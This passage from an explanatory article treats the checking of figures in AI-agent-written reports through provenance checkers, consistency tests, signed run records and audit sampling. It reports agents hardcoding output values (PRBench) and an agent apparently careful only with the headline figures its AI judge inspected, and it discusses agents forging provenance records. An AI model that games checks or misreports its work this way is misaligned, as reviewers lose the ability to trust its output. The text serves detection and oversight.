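Another paper reported 0.1000 for an encoder, a program that compresses data. This matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker did not certify it. A human labeled it "wrong source".

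Excluding settings, the researchers had labelled 211 results. The checker certified 85 of them, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers had fixed the threshold before labelling any numbers, so they could not have tuned it to get this result. The context score was the main protection against misattribution. The decoys mainly guard against invented numbers. Without them, the checker would have certified 19% of the altered numbers instead of 1.3%.

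The checker's *recall*, the share of traceable numbers that it certifies, was only about a third. Of the 126 results it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so a reader who rejected all 126 as false would be wrong about most of them. The checker often missed traceable numbers because a sentence contained several results, which diluted the word overlap, or because a vaguely labelled entry scored higher than the correct one. A language model given the same evidence accepted far more of the traceable numbers but also more of the misattributed ones.

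If the checker certified 23% of the example report's figures, the same share as for results in the study's held-out papers, 7,700 would remain uncertified, and most of them could be right. The earlier rule that an unverifiable figure counts as wrong applies only after a reviewer has looked for the source and not found it. Certified figures should stay in the population for the random sample, since seven of the 85 were not traceable.

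The researchers also ran the checker on all the results in 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% and 63% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's two agents, and 8% to 17% for the other seven. For Anthropic's Opus 5.5 it certified 14%, although the AI judge had rated that agent's integrity highly. The judge looked at only two or three aspects of number traceability per paper, mostly involving headline results. The researchers hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported those results correctly and was less careful with the rest. If so, a reviewer who checked only headline figures would get too favourable an impression of its papers.

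*Beyond fabrication* recommends that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had their models do. An agent can still insert a value from the wrong field, but the link to the source makes the error easier to find.

### Tests that can run on every figure

A program can test all 10,000 figures for contradictions within the report without checking any source. The reviewer should run these tests before freezing the report and drawing the sample, so that the agent can correct any errors.

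The most useful test for the example report is to recompute totals and ratios. If a table lists 400 slow chargers, 600 fast ones and a total of 1,100, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The program has to allow for rounding, since correctly rounded percentages may add up to 99 or 101. This test misses errors that carry through consistently, like the one in city 37. It also can't check a figure that isn't part of any total or ratio.

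Statcheck is a program that does something similar for statistical tests. Research papers often report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value, which can be calculated from the other two. A two-sided t-test with a statistic of 2.20 and 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.036, so a paper that reports 0.01 contains a mistake. *Beyond fabrication* recounts that researchers ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But statcheck won't catch an agent that invents a test statistic and correctly calculates the p-value from it, or one that runs a correct test on the wrong data.

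The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is mathematically possible. Suppose 25 drivers rate their local chargers from 1 to 5 in whole numbers. The sum of the ratings must be a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.04. An average of 3.48 is possible, but 3.47 is not. An invented average with two decimal places has about a one in four chance of passing. With 100 or more drivers, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can't rule any out. It also doesn't work for quantities that can take any value, such as charging time.

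Digit-frequency tests examine a large set of numbers together. In many datasets that span several orders of magnitude, such as city populations, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly, so a departure from the pattern can be a reason to look closer.

This would be little help with the example report. Suppose all 10,000 figures followed Benford's law, and the agent replaced 100 of them with invented numbers whose first digits were evenly spread. The share beginning with 1 would fall from 30.1% to 29.9%, but chance alone typically moves it by about half a percentage point. Many of the figures, such as percentages and cars per charger, also fall in a narrow range where the law doesn't apply. Misattributed numbers are real measurements, so their digits usually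 look normal.

### Good records of bad figures

Provenance records show where a number came from, but not whether the source or method is any good. The researchers who build these systems acknowledge this. Solatorio does not claim that the database is correct, and the checker in *Beyond fabrication* may certify a number from a badly designed experiment. The charger register might include chargers that broke down years ago. Gunsilius and colleagues tested agents whose results anyone could reproduce from the code, but the agents had chosen those results from many analyses.

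Records still make it easier to judge sources and methods. The figures for all 200 cities in the example report rely on the same two registers, so an hour spent checking how the charger register defines "public" helps the reviewer assess every figure that uses it. If the definition is unsuitable, a program can use the records to list the affected figures. Without the records, the reviewer might not realise that those figures share a source.

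More seriously, the record itself may be false. The documentation for prov, a Python library for W3C's provenance format, describes provenance as somebody's account of what happened and notes that two conflicting accounts can both be valid. W3C therefore lets users record who wrote a provenance record and when. If the agent wrote the record, the confusion that produced a wrong figure may also have produced a matching wrong source, and an agent that invented a result could also invent the run it came from.

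Software developers face a similar problem when they distribute programs, because an attacker may tamper with a program and then forge the record of how it was made. SLSA's *Build*, part of a software security standard, defines three levels of protection, and the last column below applies them to AI-written reports:

| Level | Software | AI-written report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists but is trivial to forge | The agent writes its own record |
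| 2 | The platform that builds the software writes and signs the record | The system that runs the scripts writes and signs the record |
| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | The agent's code also can't reach the signing key or interfere with other runs |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the record. At level 2, an agent can no longer alter a record afterwards without detection, although SLSA warns that an attack may still be easy. Level 3 makes forgery much harder because the agent's scripts cannot sign anything themselves. For outside sources such as the vehicle register, the system should also download the file directly and keep a copy, so that the agent can't supply an altered one.

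Even at level 3, a signed record shows only that a particular script produced a particular output. In PRBench, some agents wrote code that filled the output files with fixed values. The system would correctly record that the code had produced those files, the signature would be valid, and rerunning the code would give the same values.

To catch this, the reviewer has to read the code behind the sampled figures or test whether the output depends on the data. For city 37, the reviewer could double the number of electric cars in a copy of the register and run the script again. The ratio should rise from 20 to 40. If it stays at 20, the script is not using the register, whatever the record shows. This test works better against shortcuts than against careful fraud, because someone who wrote the script to deceive could make it respond to such changes and still report a false ratio.

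## Choosing how many figures to check

The reviewer of the example report can check 300 of its 10,000 figures. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the 10,000 are wrong, which the reviewer doesn't know. But the reviewer can calculate how likely 300 checks are to catch at least one error if 10, 100 or 200 figures are wrong. The arithmetic is simplest when every figure has the same chance of selection and the reviewer recognises every wrong figure in the sample.

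### The chance of missing every error

If a document has ten figures, two of them wrong, and a reviewer checks three at random, the first figure checked has an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are correct, so the second has a 7 in 9 chance. If that one is also correct, the third has a 6 in 8 chance. Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.47, so the reviewer has a 47% chance of finding nothing wrong.

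For a document with n figures, f of them wrong, and b checks, the chance of finding nothing wrong is

C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of different samples of b figures that a reviewer could draw from n. The formula divides the number of samples that contain only correct figures by the number of all possible samples. In the small example, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain only correct figures, which is 47% again. For large numbers, a spreadsheet's hypergeometric function gives the answer.

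Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, point out that the answer stays the same if b and f swap places. This allows a shortcut, in which a reviewer starts from the wrong figures and works out how likely each one is to be left out of the sample. In the example report, that chance is 97%. If 100 figures are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.97 to the power of 100, or 4.8%. The exact answer is 4.7%.

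A simpler approximation is exp(−bf/n). Here bf/n is the average number of wrong figures in a sample, which is 300 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 3 in this case, and exp(−3) is 5.0%. The approximation works well when b and f are both small compared with n. In short documents it overstates the chance of a miss. With ten figures, two wrong, and five checks, it gives 37%, but the exact chance is 22%.

For the example report, the exact formula gives these results:

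| Wrong figures among 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 50 | 78% | about 580 |
| 100 | 95% | about 294 |
| 200 | 99.8% | about 148 |

To get the last column without trying one sample size after another, a reviewer can use a formula that Aslam and colleagues derived for election audits, in which officials recount the paper ballots from a sample of precincts:

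b = (n − (f − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/f))

The formula is meant to be simple enough for an official to work out on a pocket calculator. In its designers' tests with up to 10,000 items, the result, rounded up, was never too small and never more than one too large.

A random sample of 300 figures is very likely to include at least one error if the report has 200 wrong figures, but will usually include none if it has ten. A 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten would require about 430 hours of checking, and the reviewer has 50. Even that larger sample would include only two or three of the ten errors on average, and the rest would stay in the report.

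### What a clean sample rules out

The upper bound of about 1% after 300 clean checks is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If p is the error rate, each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a correct figure, so the reviewer needs to solve

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. In general, the upper bound after b clean checks is about 3/b. This is called the *rule of three*. The exact formula accounts for the reviewer never checking the same figure twice. For the example report, it gives an upper bound of 97 wrong figures, compared with the 100 that 1% implies.

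Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without one can rule out only complication rates above 5%. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30. With ten clean checks, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, compared with the exact bound of 26%.

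For 99% confidence, *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) suggests replacing the 3 with a 5, or more precisely 4.6. With 4.6, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 checks with no errors rises to about 1.5%.

A reviewer can also use the rule in reverse, to plan the smallest sample that will show the error rate is acceptable if the sample contains no errors. Auditors call this *discovery sampling*. According to the AICPA guide, it takes 29 figures with no errors to support a tolerable rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 149 for 2%. The ministry's limit is 2%, so half the reviewer's budget would be enough if the sample contains no errors.

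Large audit firms often use even smaller samples. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six firms about their tests of companies' internal procedures. The firms typically planned for no deviations, and their policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items. If 22 items show no deviations, an auditor can be 90% confident that the deviation rate is no more than 10%. That limit would be far too lenient for the charging report, but auditors combine these samples with other evidence.

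The method also works for whole records of an AI agent's work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that someone must read 59 transcripts of agents taking a test, and find no flaw of a given type, to rule out that type of flaw in more than 5% of the transcripts. The number rises to 119 if the reader overlooks half of the flaws.

All these numbers assume that the reviewer chose the sample size in advance, because stopping early calls for different formulas.

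### When the length of the report matters

The sample size needed to limit the error rate hardly depends on the report's length. A longer report does need a larger sample if the reviewer wants to find a fixed number of errors.

Rivest compares the second case to sand with a certain share of black grains. If the sand is well mixed, a handful will almost certainly include a black grain, whether it came from a cup or a beach. If 1% of a report's figures are wrong, each random check has a 1% chance of finding one, however long the report is. If the number of wrong figures is fixed at ten, that chance falls as the report grows.

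| Figures in the report | Checks for a 95% chance of catching an error if 1% are wrong | The same if ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 | about 2,590 |
| 100,000 | 298 | about 25,900 |

Very short documents need fewer checks, because the sample covers much of the whole. In the AICPA guide's example, with a tolerable rate of 5% and an expected rate of about 1%, the auditor needs 45 items from a population of 50, 90 from 1,000 and 93 from 100,000.

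Which column of the table applies depends on how people will use the report. A researcher who averages the figures for all 200 cities needs a low error rate, but ten errors may not affect the average much. A city, however, could lose its grant because of a single wrong ratio, even if the other 9,999 figures are correct. That is a good reason to check all 50 headline figures, whatever the sample of the rest shows.

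Checking a fixed percentage ignores this distinction. California required election officials to check 1% of precincts when Rivest wrote his paper. In a county with 400 precincts, that means four. If ten of the 400 had wrong counts, officials checking four would catch at least one only about 10% of the time, and they would have to check 103 for a 95% chance. For a report with a million figures, 1% means 10,000 checks, although 300 checks that find no errors are enough to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to about 1%.

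### How far to trust a report that passes

A clean sample from an agent with a good record is more reassuring than one from an agent whose last five reports were full of errors. The rule of three doesn't account for an agent's record, because it uses only the number of checks.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people should include what they already know in their estimates. They also prefer candid estimates to conservative ones, because using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose a reviewer has checked 30 figures by one agent and found no errors, and 300 by another and found two. The upper bounds on their error rates are about 10% and 2%. Anyone who chose the agent with the lower bound would pick the second, although it is the only one known to have made a mistake. The first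 agent's bound is higher only because the reviewer has checked so few of its figures.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, apply this approach to AI-written documents. They define the *Predictive Value of Pass* (PVP) as the probability that a document is reliable, given that a random check of some of its claims found nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule,

PVP = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

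where p is the probability that the document was reliable before anyone checked it, and q is the chance that an unreliable document passes, which comes from the formula C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b). A reliable document contains no false or unsupported claims, so it always passes.

Imagine 1,000 documents with ten claims each. Half are reliable, and each of the others has two wrong claims. A reviewer checks five random claims per document. All 500 reliable documents pass, and so do about 111 of the 500 unreliable ones, because the chance of missing both wrong claims (q) is 22%. The share of passing documents that are reliable (the PVP) is therefore 500 ÷ 611, or 0.82.

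Suppose every document has 80 claims, and the unreliable ones still have only two wrong. If the reviewer still checks five, q rises to 88% and about 439 unreliable documents pass. The PVP falls to 500 ÷ 939, or 0.53, so passing the check raises the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 53%. Overall, 94% of the documents now pass, up from 61%. A reviewer who judged the AI system by its pass rate would think it had improved.

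To keep the PVP at 0.8, the reviewer has to check five of ten claims but 40 of 80. To keep it at 0.9, the reviewer has to check seven of ten or 53 of 80. Bańka and Chudziak therefore recommend that organisations either check more claims as documents get longer or limit document length. The PVP falls much less if the number of wrong claims grows with the document. When 20% of claims were wrong at every length, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.76.

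Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents built from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or not. They built 1,000 documents of each type and length and simulated 20 checks of each one. The PVP fell from 0.820 to 0.532, almost exactly as the formula predicts. This is unsurprising, since the program picked claims at random and looked up the right answer for each. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how errors are distributed in documents that an AI system wrote, or how well real reviewers would spot them. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge both limits, and add that real errors may be related to each other and differ in importance.

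Applying the PVP to the example report shows how much it depends on the assumptions:

| Probability that the report has no errors, before checking | Wrong figures if it does have errors | Probability after 300 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 96% |
| 50% | 10 | 58% |
| 90% | 10 | 92% |

A reviewer who has fully checked several earlier reports by the same agent has some basis for choosing a row. Otherwise, it is more honest to give the upper bound, or to show the ministry several rows so it can see how the answer changes.

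The PVP can then help the ministry decide whether to use the report. If using an unreliable report would do four times as much harm as using a reliable one would do good, the ministry should use the report only if the PVP is at least 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%.

### Errors that come in clusters

AI errors often occur together, as when one incorrect input makes several ratios wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026) measured errors in an AI system's replies during software development sessions. Between a fifth and a quarter of the replies contained an error, and around 8% contained two or more. If the errors had been spread randomly across replies of equal length, only 2% to 3% would have contained two or more. Longer replies contain more claims that could be wrong, which may explain some of the difference.

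People sometimes conclude that random sampling will miss such errors because they are all in a few places. But the formula for a miss contains only the number of figures, the number of wrong ones and the number of checks. It doesn't matter where the wrong figures are, as long as the reviewer draws individual figures at random from the whole report. Clustering causes trouble when the reviewer draws groups of figures instead. In the example report, checking 300 figures could mean checking all the figures from six of the 200 scripts:

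| Location of the 100 wrong figures | Chance that 300 random figures catch one | Chance that six whole scripts catch one |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 100 scripts | 95% | 99% |
| 25 in each of four scripts | 95% | 12% |
| 50 in each of two scripts | 95% | 6% |

In the last row, the reviewer catches an error only by picking one of the two bad scripts. To have a 95% chance of doing so, the reviewer would have to check 155 scripts, or 7,750 figures. Checking whole scripts works slightly better than checking random figures when the errors are spread thinly, but the reviewer can't know in advance whether they are.

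Choosing whole scripts is practical because each further figure takes less time to check once reviewers have opened the data and understood the code. But if six random scripts contain no errors, reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 77 of the 200 scripts contain errors. It would be a mistake to treat the result as 300 separate checks and use the rule of three to claim an error rate below 1%. Election auditors face the same choice. In 2010 Verified Voting, a US group that works on election security, co-sponsored a meeting on checking smaller batches of ballots, because recounting whole precincts often means counting many more ballots than necessary.

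Checking consecutive pages has the same weakness, which can be worse if neighbouring pages share a source. If the report lists cities by region and the agent misread one region's data, checking 30 pages from another region will not reveal the error. The AICPA guide gives the example of an auditor who checks every payment made on three days of the year. The auditor has sampled only three of about 250 business days, however many payments those days include, and three is generally too few to support a conclusion.

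Taking figures at regular intervals can go wrong too. The AICPA guide describes a payroll list where each crew leader comes before nine workers. An auditor who takes every tenth name will get either all the crew leaders or none. In the example report, every script produces 50 figures in the same order, so a reviewer who takes every 50th figure will check the same item for all 200 cities and nothing else.

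Instead, the reviewer can pick one figure at random from each of the 200 scripts. This is certain to expose any script whose 50 figures are all wrong, whereas drawing 300 figures at random from the whole report would leave about 43 scripts unchecked. Spreading the checks evenly also doesn't make scattered errors harder to find. If 100 scripts have one wrong figure each, one check per script has about an 87% chance of catching at least one error, the same as 200 checks drawn at random from the whole report.

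Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose the ministry orders a new report every month and the June report passes. In July the vehicle register adds a column, and all 200 scripts read the wrong one. The June sample contained none of July's figures, so it could not have revealed the problem. The AICPA guide notes that sample results apply only to the population from which the auditor drew the sample.

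If the ministry wants a conclusion about the whole year, the reviewer has to sample from the whole year. For 12 monthly reports of equal length, that could mean 25 random checks a month. If all 300 checks found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1% for the year but about 11% for any single month. If a fault made 5% of the figures wrong in the July report alone, the reviewer would have about a one in four chance of finding none of those errors.

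### Accepting a report with a few errors

Discovery sampling accepts a report only if the sample has no errors, so it often rejects good work. *Acceptance sampling*, which factories use to decide whether to accept a batch of parts, allows some errors. A plan consists of a sample size and an *acceptance number*, the largest number of wrong items the sample can contain for the batch to pass.

An *operating curve* shows how often a plan accepts batches at each error rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that checks 52 items and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. It accepts 99.8% of batches with 1% of items defective, 93% at a defect rate of 3%, 74% at 5% and about 12% at 12%. Designers usually fix two points on the curve, one at an error rate the buyer considers good and one at a rate the buyer considers bad. The chance of rejecting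 a batch at the good rate is the *producer's risk*, and the chance of accepting one at the bad rate is the *consumer's risk*. If the good rate is 3% and the bad rate is 12%, the producer's risk in NIST's example is 7% and the consumer's risk is about 12%.

That plan would be useless to the ministry, because it accepts 98% of batches with an error rate of 2%, the most the ministry will tolerate. Here are two plans that suit the example report better:

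| Wrong figures among 10,000 | Accepted with 148 checks and no errors allowed | Accepted with 300 checks and up to two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 86% | 99.7% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 47% | 81% |
| 100 (1%) | 22% | 42% |
| 200 (2%) | 5% | 6% |
| 300 (3%) | 1% | 0.5% |

The plans protect the ministry about equally well, since under either one it accepts a report with 200 wrong figures about one time in 20. But a report with 50 wrong figures, well within the limit, fails the smaller check more than half the time and the larger one only 19% of the time. The extra 152 checks mainly spare the ministry unnecessary investigations when the agent has done good work.

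Such investigations can require more checking than the sample itself. NIST calculates the average number of checks per batch if the buyer inspects every item in each rejected batch. For batches of 10,000 items with 3% defective, its plan requires an average of about 750 checks, although the sample is only 52. Under the same policy, the ministry's 300-check plan would require an average of about 5,900 checks per report when 1% of the figures are wrong, because it would reject 58% of such reports.

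The closer the true error rate is to the limit, the larger the sample has to be to tell them apart. In the AICPA guide's examples, the tolerable rate is 5%. An auditor who expects no deviations needs 59 items, rising to 93 for an expected rate of 1%, 181 for 2% and 361 for 3%. So if the agent's past reports had error rates of around 1.5%, a sample of 300 would probably be too small to show that its next report is below 2%.

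Reviewers may also need a large sample if they want to estimate the error rate, not just accept or reject the report. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 of 14,274 medical claims that an AI checker had accepted. The sample included 89 claims chosen at random and 11 that a second AI model had disputed. Five of the 100 were wrong. After adjusting for how the claims were chosen, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%, or 95 to 963 claims. Halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many checks.

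## Checking the riskier figures more often

Most of the sampling plans so far give every figure the same chance of selection, but an error in a figure that decides a city's grant matters far more than most other errors. A reviewer can check important or doubtful figures more often and still draw valid conclusions about the whole report, as long as the calculation accounts for each figure's chance of selection.

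The simplest way is to check every figure where even one error would be unacceptable, here the 50 headline figures, and use the other 250 checks on a random sample of the remaining 9,950. If 100 of those 9,950 are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is about 92%, compared with about 95% if the reviewer spreads all 300 checks randomly over the whole report. The chance is slightly lower, but the reviewer can correct any headline figure that is wrong.

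The results for the two groups need to be scaled up separately. Suppose the reviewer finds two errors among the headline figures and three among the other 250 figures checked. Each headline figure represents only itself, while each of the other 250 represents about 40 figures. The correct estimate is therefore 2 + (3 × 39.8), or about 121 wrong figures, which is 1.2% of the figures in the report. Pooling the two groups would give five errors in 300 checks, or 1.7%, and overestimate the total at about 167.

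### Dividing the figures into strata

The reviewer can also divide the remaining figures into *strata*, groups that are sampled separately. Auditors often group items by their recorded value or by the controls that apply to them. According to the PCAOB, this can reduce the sample size if the items within each group are fairly similar.

A case study in the AICPA guide shows how this works. Customers owe an electrical supplier $4.25 million on 1,100 accounts. The auditor checks all five accounts above $50,000 and decides to sample 110 of the others, dividing the checks roughly in proportion to the money in each group:

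| Accounts | Number | Total value | Checked | Overstatement found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | 5 | $500,000 | 5 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 to $50,000 | 250 | $2,500,000 | 73 | $6,300 | $21,300 |
| Under $3,000 | 845 | $1,250,000 | 37 | $750 | $15,000 |

The auditor checks 29% of the middle group but only 4% of the small accounts. The checked small accounts hold 5% of that group's money, so the auditor divides the $750 of error found in them by 0.05 to get an estimate of $15,000 for the group. The estimates for the three groups add up to $37,300, well below the tolerable $130,000, so the auditor accepts the balance.

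Dividing the checks by value makes sense when errors are measured in money. For estimating an error rate, the best number of checks in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its variability. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. For figures that are either right or wrong, the variability is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the stratum's error rate. A stratum in which nearly every figure is correct varies little, so a few checks are enough.

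In the example report, the scripts might have calculated 1,950 of the 9,950 ordinary figures and copied the other 8,000 from the registers. Earlier reports suggest error rates of 4% for the calculated figures and 0.25% for the copied ones.

| Stratum | Figures | Expected error rate | Variability | Size × variability | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | 1,950 | 4% | 0.196 | 382 | 122 |
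| Copied | 8,000 | 0.25% | 0.050 | 400 | 128 |

If the expected error rates are right, the report has 98 wrong ordinary figures. A simple random sample of 250 would include two or three of them, and its estimate of the total would typically be off by about 61. The stratified sample would include about five, and its estimate would typically be off by about 48. A simple random sample would need about 395 checks to be as precise as the stratified one.

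The expected rates are only guesses, however. If the 98 errors were spread evenly over both strata, the stratified estimate would typically be off by about 71, so the reviewer would have done better with a simple random sample. But the estimate would still be right on average, because the reviewer calculates each stratum's error rate from the checks, not the guesses.

### Monetary-unit sampling

Auditors can avoid choosing strata by making each item's chance of selection proportional to its value, a method called *monetary-unit sampling* or *probability-proportional-to-size sampling*. In effect, they sample individual dollars. According to the AICPA guide, some auditors picture each dollar as a hook that pulls in its whole transaction.

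For example, a table in the report might give the cost of new chargers in six cities, $20 million in total. To select four dollars, the reviewer uses a *sampling interval* of $5 million. The reviewer picks a random dollar in the first $5 million, say the 2 millionth, and then takes every 5 millionth dollar after it.

| City | Reported cost | Running total | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
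| A | $9 million | $9 million | 100% |
| B | $4 million | $13 million | 80% |
| C | $3 million | $16 million | 60% |
| D | $2 million | $18 million | 40% |
| E | $2 million | $20 million | 40% |
| F | $0 | $20 million | 0% |

The selected dollars are at 2, 7, 12 and 17 million. The first two belong to city A, the third to B and the last to D, so the reviewer checks three cities. Any item at least as large as the interval is certain to be checked.

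The sample size follows from the rule of three. In one of the AICPA's examples, an auditor can tolerate $15,000 of error in a $500,000 balance. Dividing $15,000 by 3 gives a sampling interval of $5,000, and dividing the balance by that interval gives a sample of 100. If all 100 are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the balance is overstated by no more than $15,000, or 3%.

The method can easily miss amounts that are too low. If city E spent $8 million but the report lists $2 million, the city has only a 40% chance of being selected, despite the $6 million error. A city that spent $2 million but was listed at $8 million would be certain to be selected. City F can't be selected, even if its true cost was $10 million. The AICPA guide therefore recommends testing zero and negative balances separately, and considering a separate test if understatements are a serious concern.

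Monetary-unit sampling suits a table of costs, but not most of the example report. Ratios and percentages don't add up to a meaningful total, and a large ratio isn't necessarily more important than a small one. If the reviewer selected ratios in proportion to their size, they would check low ratios less often. But the report would deny grants to the cities with low ratios, sometimes wrongly, as with city 37. The reviewer can instead weight each figure by the harm an error in it would do, with the highest weights for ratios close to the threshold of 22, and select figures in proportion to those weights.

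### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

A sample that favors riskier figures usually has a higher error rate than the full set of figures. To correct for this, the reviewer counts each error as one divided by the figure's probability of selection, which is called *inverse-probability weighting*, or the Horvitz–Thompson method. A wrong figure with a 25% chance of selection counts as four errors, because on average the sample contains one in four such figures.

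A wrong figure with selection probability p adds 1/p to the estimate when it is in the sample and nothing when it isn't. On average it adds p × 1/p, which is one error. The same holds for every wrong figure in the report, so the estimate is right on average whatever the selection probabilities are, as long as none of them is zero.

Auditors do the same calculation with money. In an AICPA example with an interval of $5,000, the auditor finds that an item recorded at $500 is worth $250. The item had a 10% chance of selection, so the $250 error counts as $2,500. Another item, recorded at $10, had a 0.2% chance of selection and is overstated by $1, which counts as $500. A $10,000 item was certain to be selected, so its $1,000 error counts as $1,000. The six errors in the sample add up to $1,426, but the estimated error in the whole balance is $13,000, with an upper bound of $35,253.

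For the example report, suppose 500 of the 9,950 ordinary figures look suspicious, perhaps because they changed a lot since last year. The reviewer spends half of the 250 checks on them:

| Group | Figures | Checks | Wrong figures found | Each counts as | Estimated wrong figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 500 | 125 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Ordinary-looking | 9,450 | 125 | 1 | 75.6 | 76 |

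The raw error rate is 16 in 250, or 6.4%. The weighted estimate is 136 wrong figures, or 1.4%. Most of the wrong figures are probably among those that look fine.

If the reviewer had used all 250 checks on suspicious figures, they would probably have found about 30 errors instead of 16. But they couldn't have told whether suspicious figures were wrong more often than the others, because they wouldn't have checked any of the others.

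The table also shows a weakness of the method. One error among the ordinary-looking figures accounts for more than half of the estimate. Without it the estimate would have been 60, and with one more it would have been 211. The problem gets worse as selection probabilities get smaller. If a program rates a figure as so safe that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, and a check finds it wrong, it counts as 10,000 errors, which is more than the number of ordinary figures in the report.

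The reviewer should therefore set a minimum selection probability. With a minimum of 1%, no error can count as more than 100. This gives every figure some chance of being checked and uses about 100 of the 250 checks, leaving 150 for the figures that seem riskier. An opponent who knows how the reviewer rates risk still can't find a figure that is safe to falsify.

### Tax audits

Tax authorities should audit the most suspicious returns to recover unpaid tax, but they need a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally run separate audits for the two purposes. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could serve both.

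They used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated those returns as if they were the whole population, so they knew the right answer for every return. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It then saw how much extra tax each of the 600 taxpayers owed and estimated the average for all the returns. A machine learning model predicted the amount for each return, and the methods differed in how they used its predictions:

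- The *greedy* method always chose the returns with the highest predictions. For the estimate, the model filled in the returns that nobody had audited.
- A mixed method did the same, but chose about one return in ten at random.
- *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, which Henderson and colleagues invented, grouped returns with similar predictions into strata. It drew more often from the riskier strata, chose at random within each one, and weighted the results by inverse probability.

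| Method | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Scatter between runs | Audits that recovered almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The third column shows how far the average estimate over 20 runs was from the truth, and the fourth shows the standard deviation of the estimates across those runs. The greedy method recovered the most money, but its estimates were consistently wrong. Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much as random audits, and its estimates were almost exactly right on average.

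Any single estimate from Adaptive Bin Sampling could still be far off. Counting both average error and scatter, its estimates typically missed by about 25%, against about 10% for the mixed method. Henderson and colleagues still prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because US agencies need estimates without systematic bias, which the researchers consider unacceptable for many public purposes. Scatter also averages out if an agency repeats the exercise every year, but bias does not. A ministry with only one report to judge can't average out the scatter, which is a reason to spend a good part of the budget on checking ordinary-looking figures.

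The IRS has since adopted a version of this. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the IRS used to draw a stratified random sample of 12,500 to 14,200 returns a year. Budget cuts reduced this to about 4,000. Starting with returns for 2019, the IRS has used AI models to help choose the sample. In most years, it draws 1,500 from all returns, so every return has a chance of selection, and another 2,500 from those with the highest predicted underpayment.

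Even with better targeting, a smaller sample makes estimates less certain. IRS officials told GAO that this would happen to the estimate of all unpaid tax. Estimates for particular groups lose the most certainty. The old sample contained more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low-income workers, and the new one contains fewer than 500. The IRS is looking for ways to fill such gaps with results from its ordinary audits, but it does not choose returns for those audits at random.

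No one yet knows whether the new method works better. The IRS ran both methods for one year, then stopped using the old one before evaluating the results. By August 2025 it had documented how the models work but had put a process for validating them on hold. A shortage of audits could also weaken the models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that IRS officials expect staff cuts to reduce the number of audits, which may leave too little data to retrain the models when tax laws change.

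### Checking medical data against the source

Organisations that run clinical trials have a similar problem. They send monitors to hospitals to compare trial data with patients' records, and they have to decide which hospitals to visit and how much to check.

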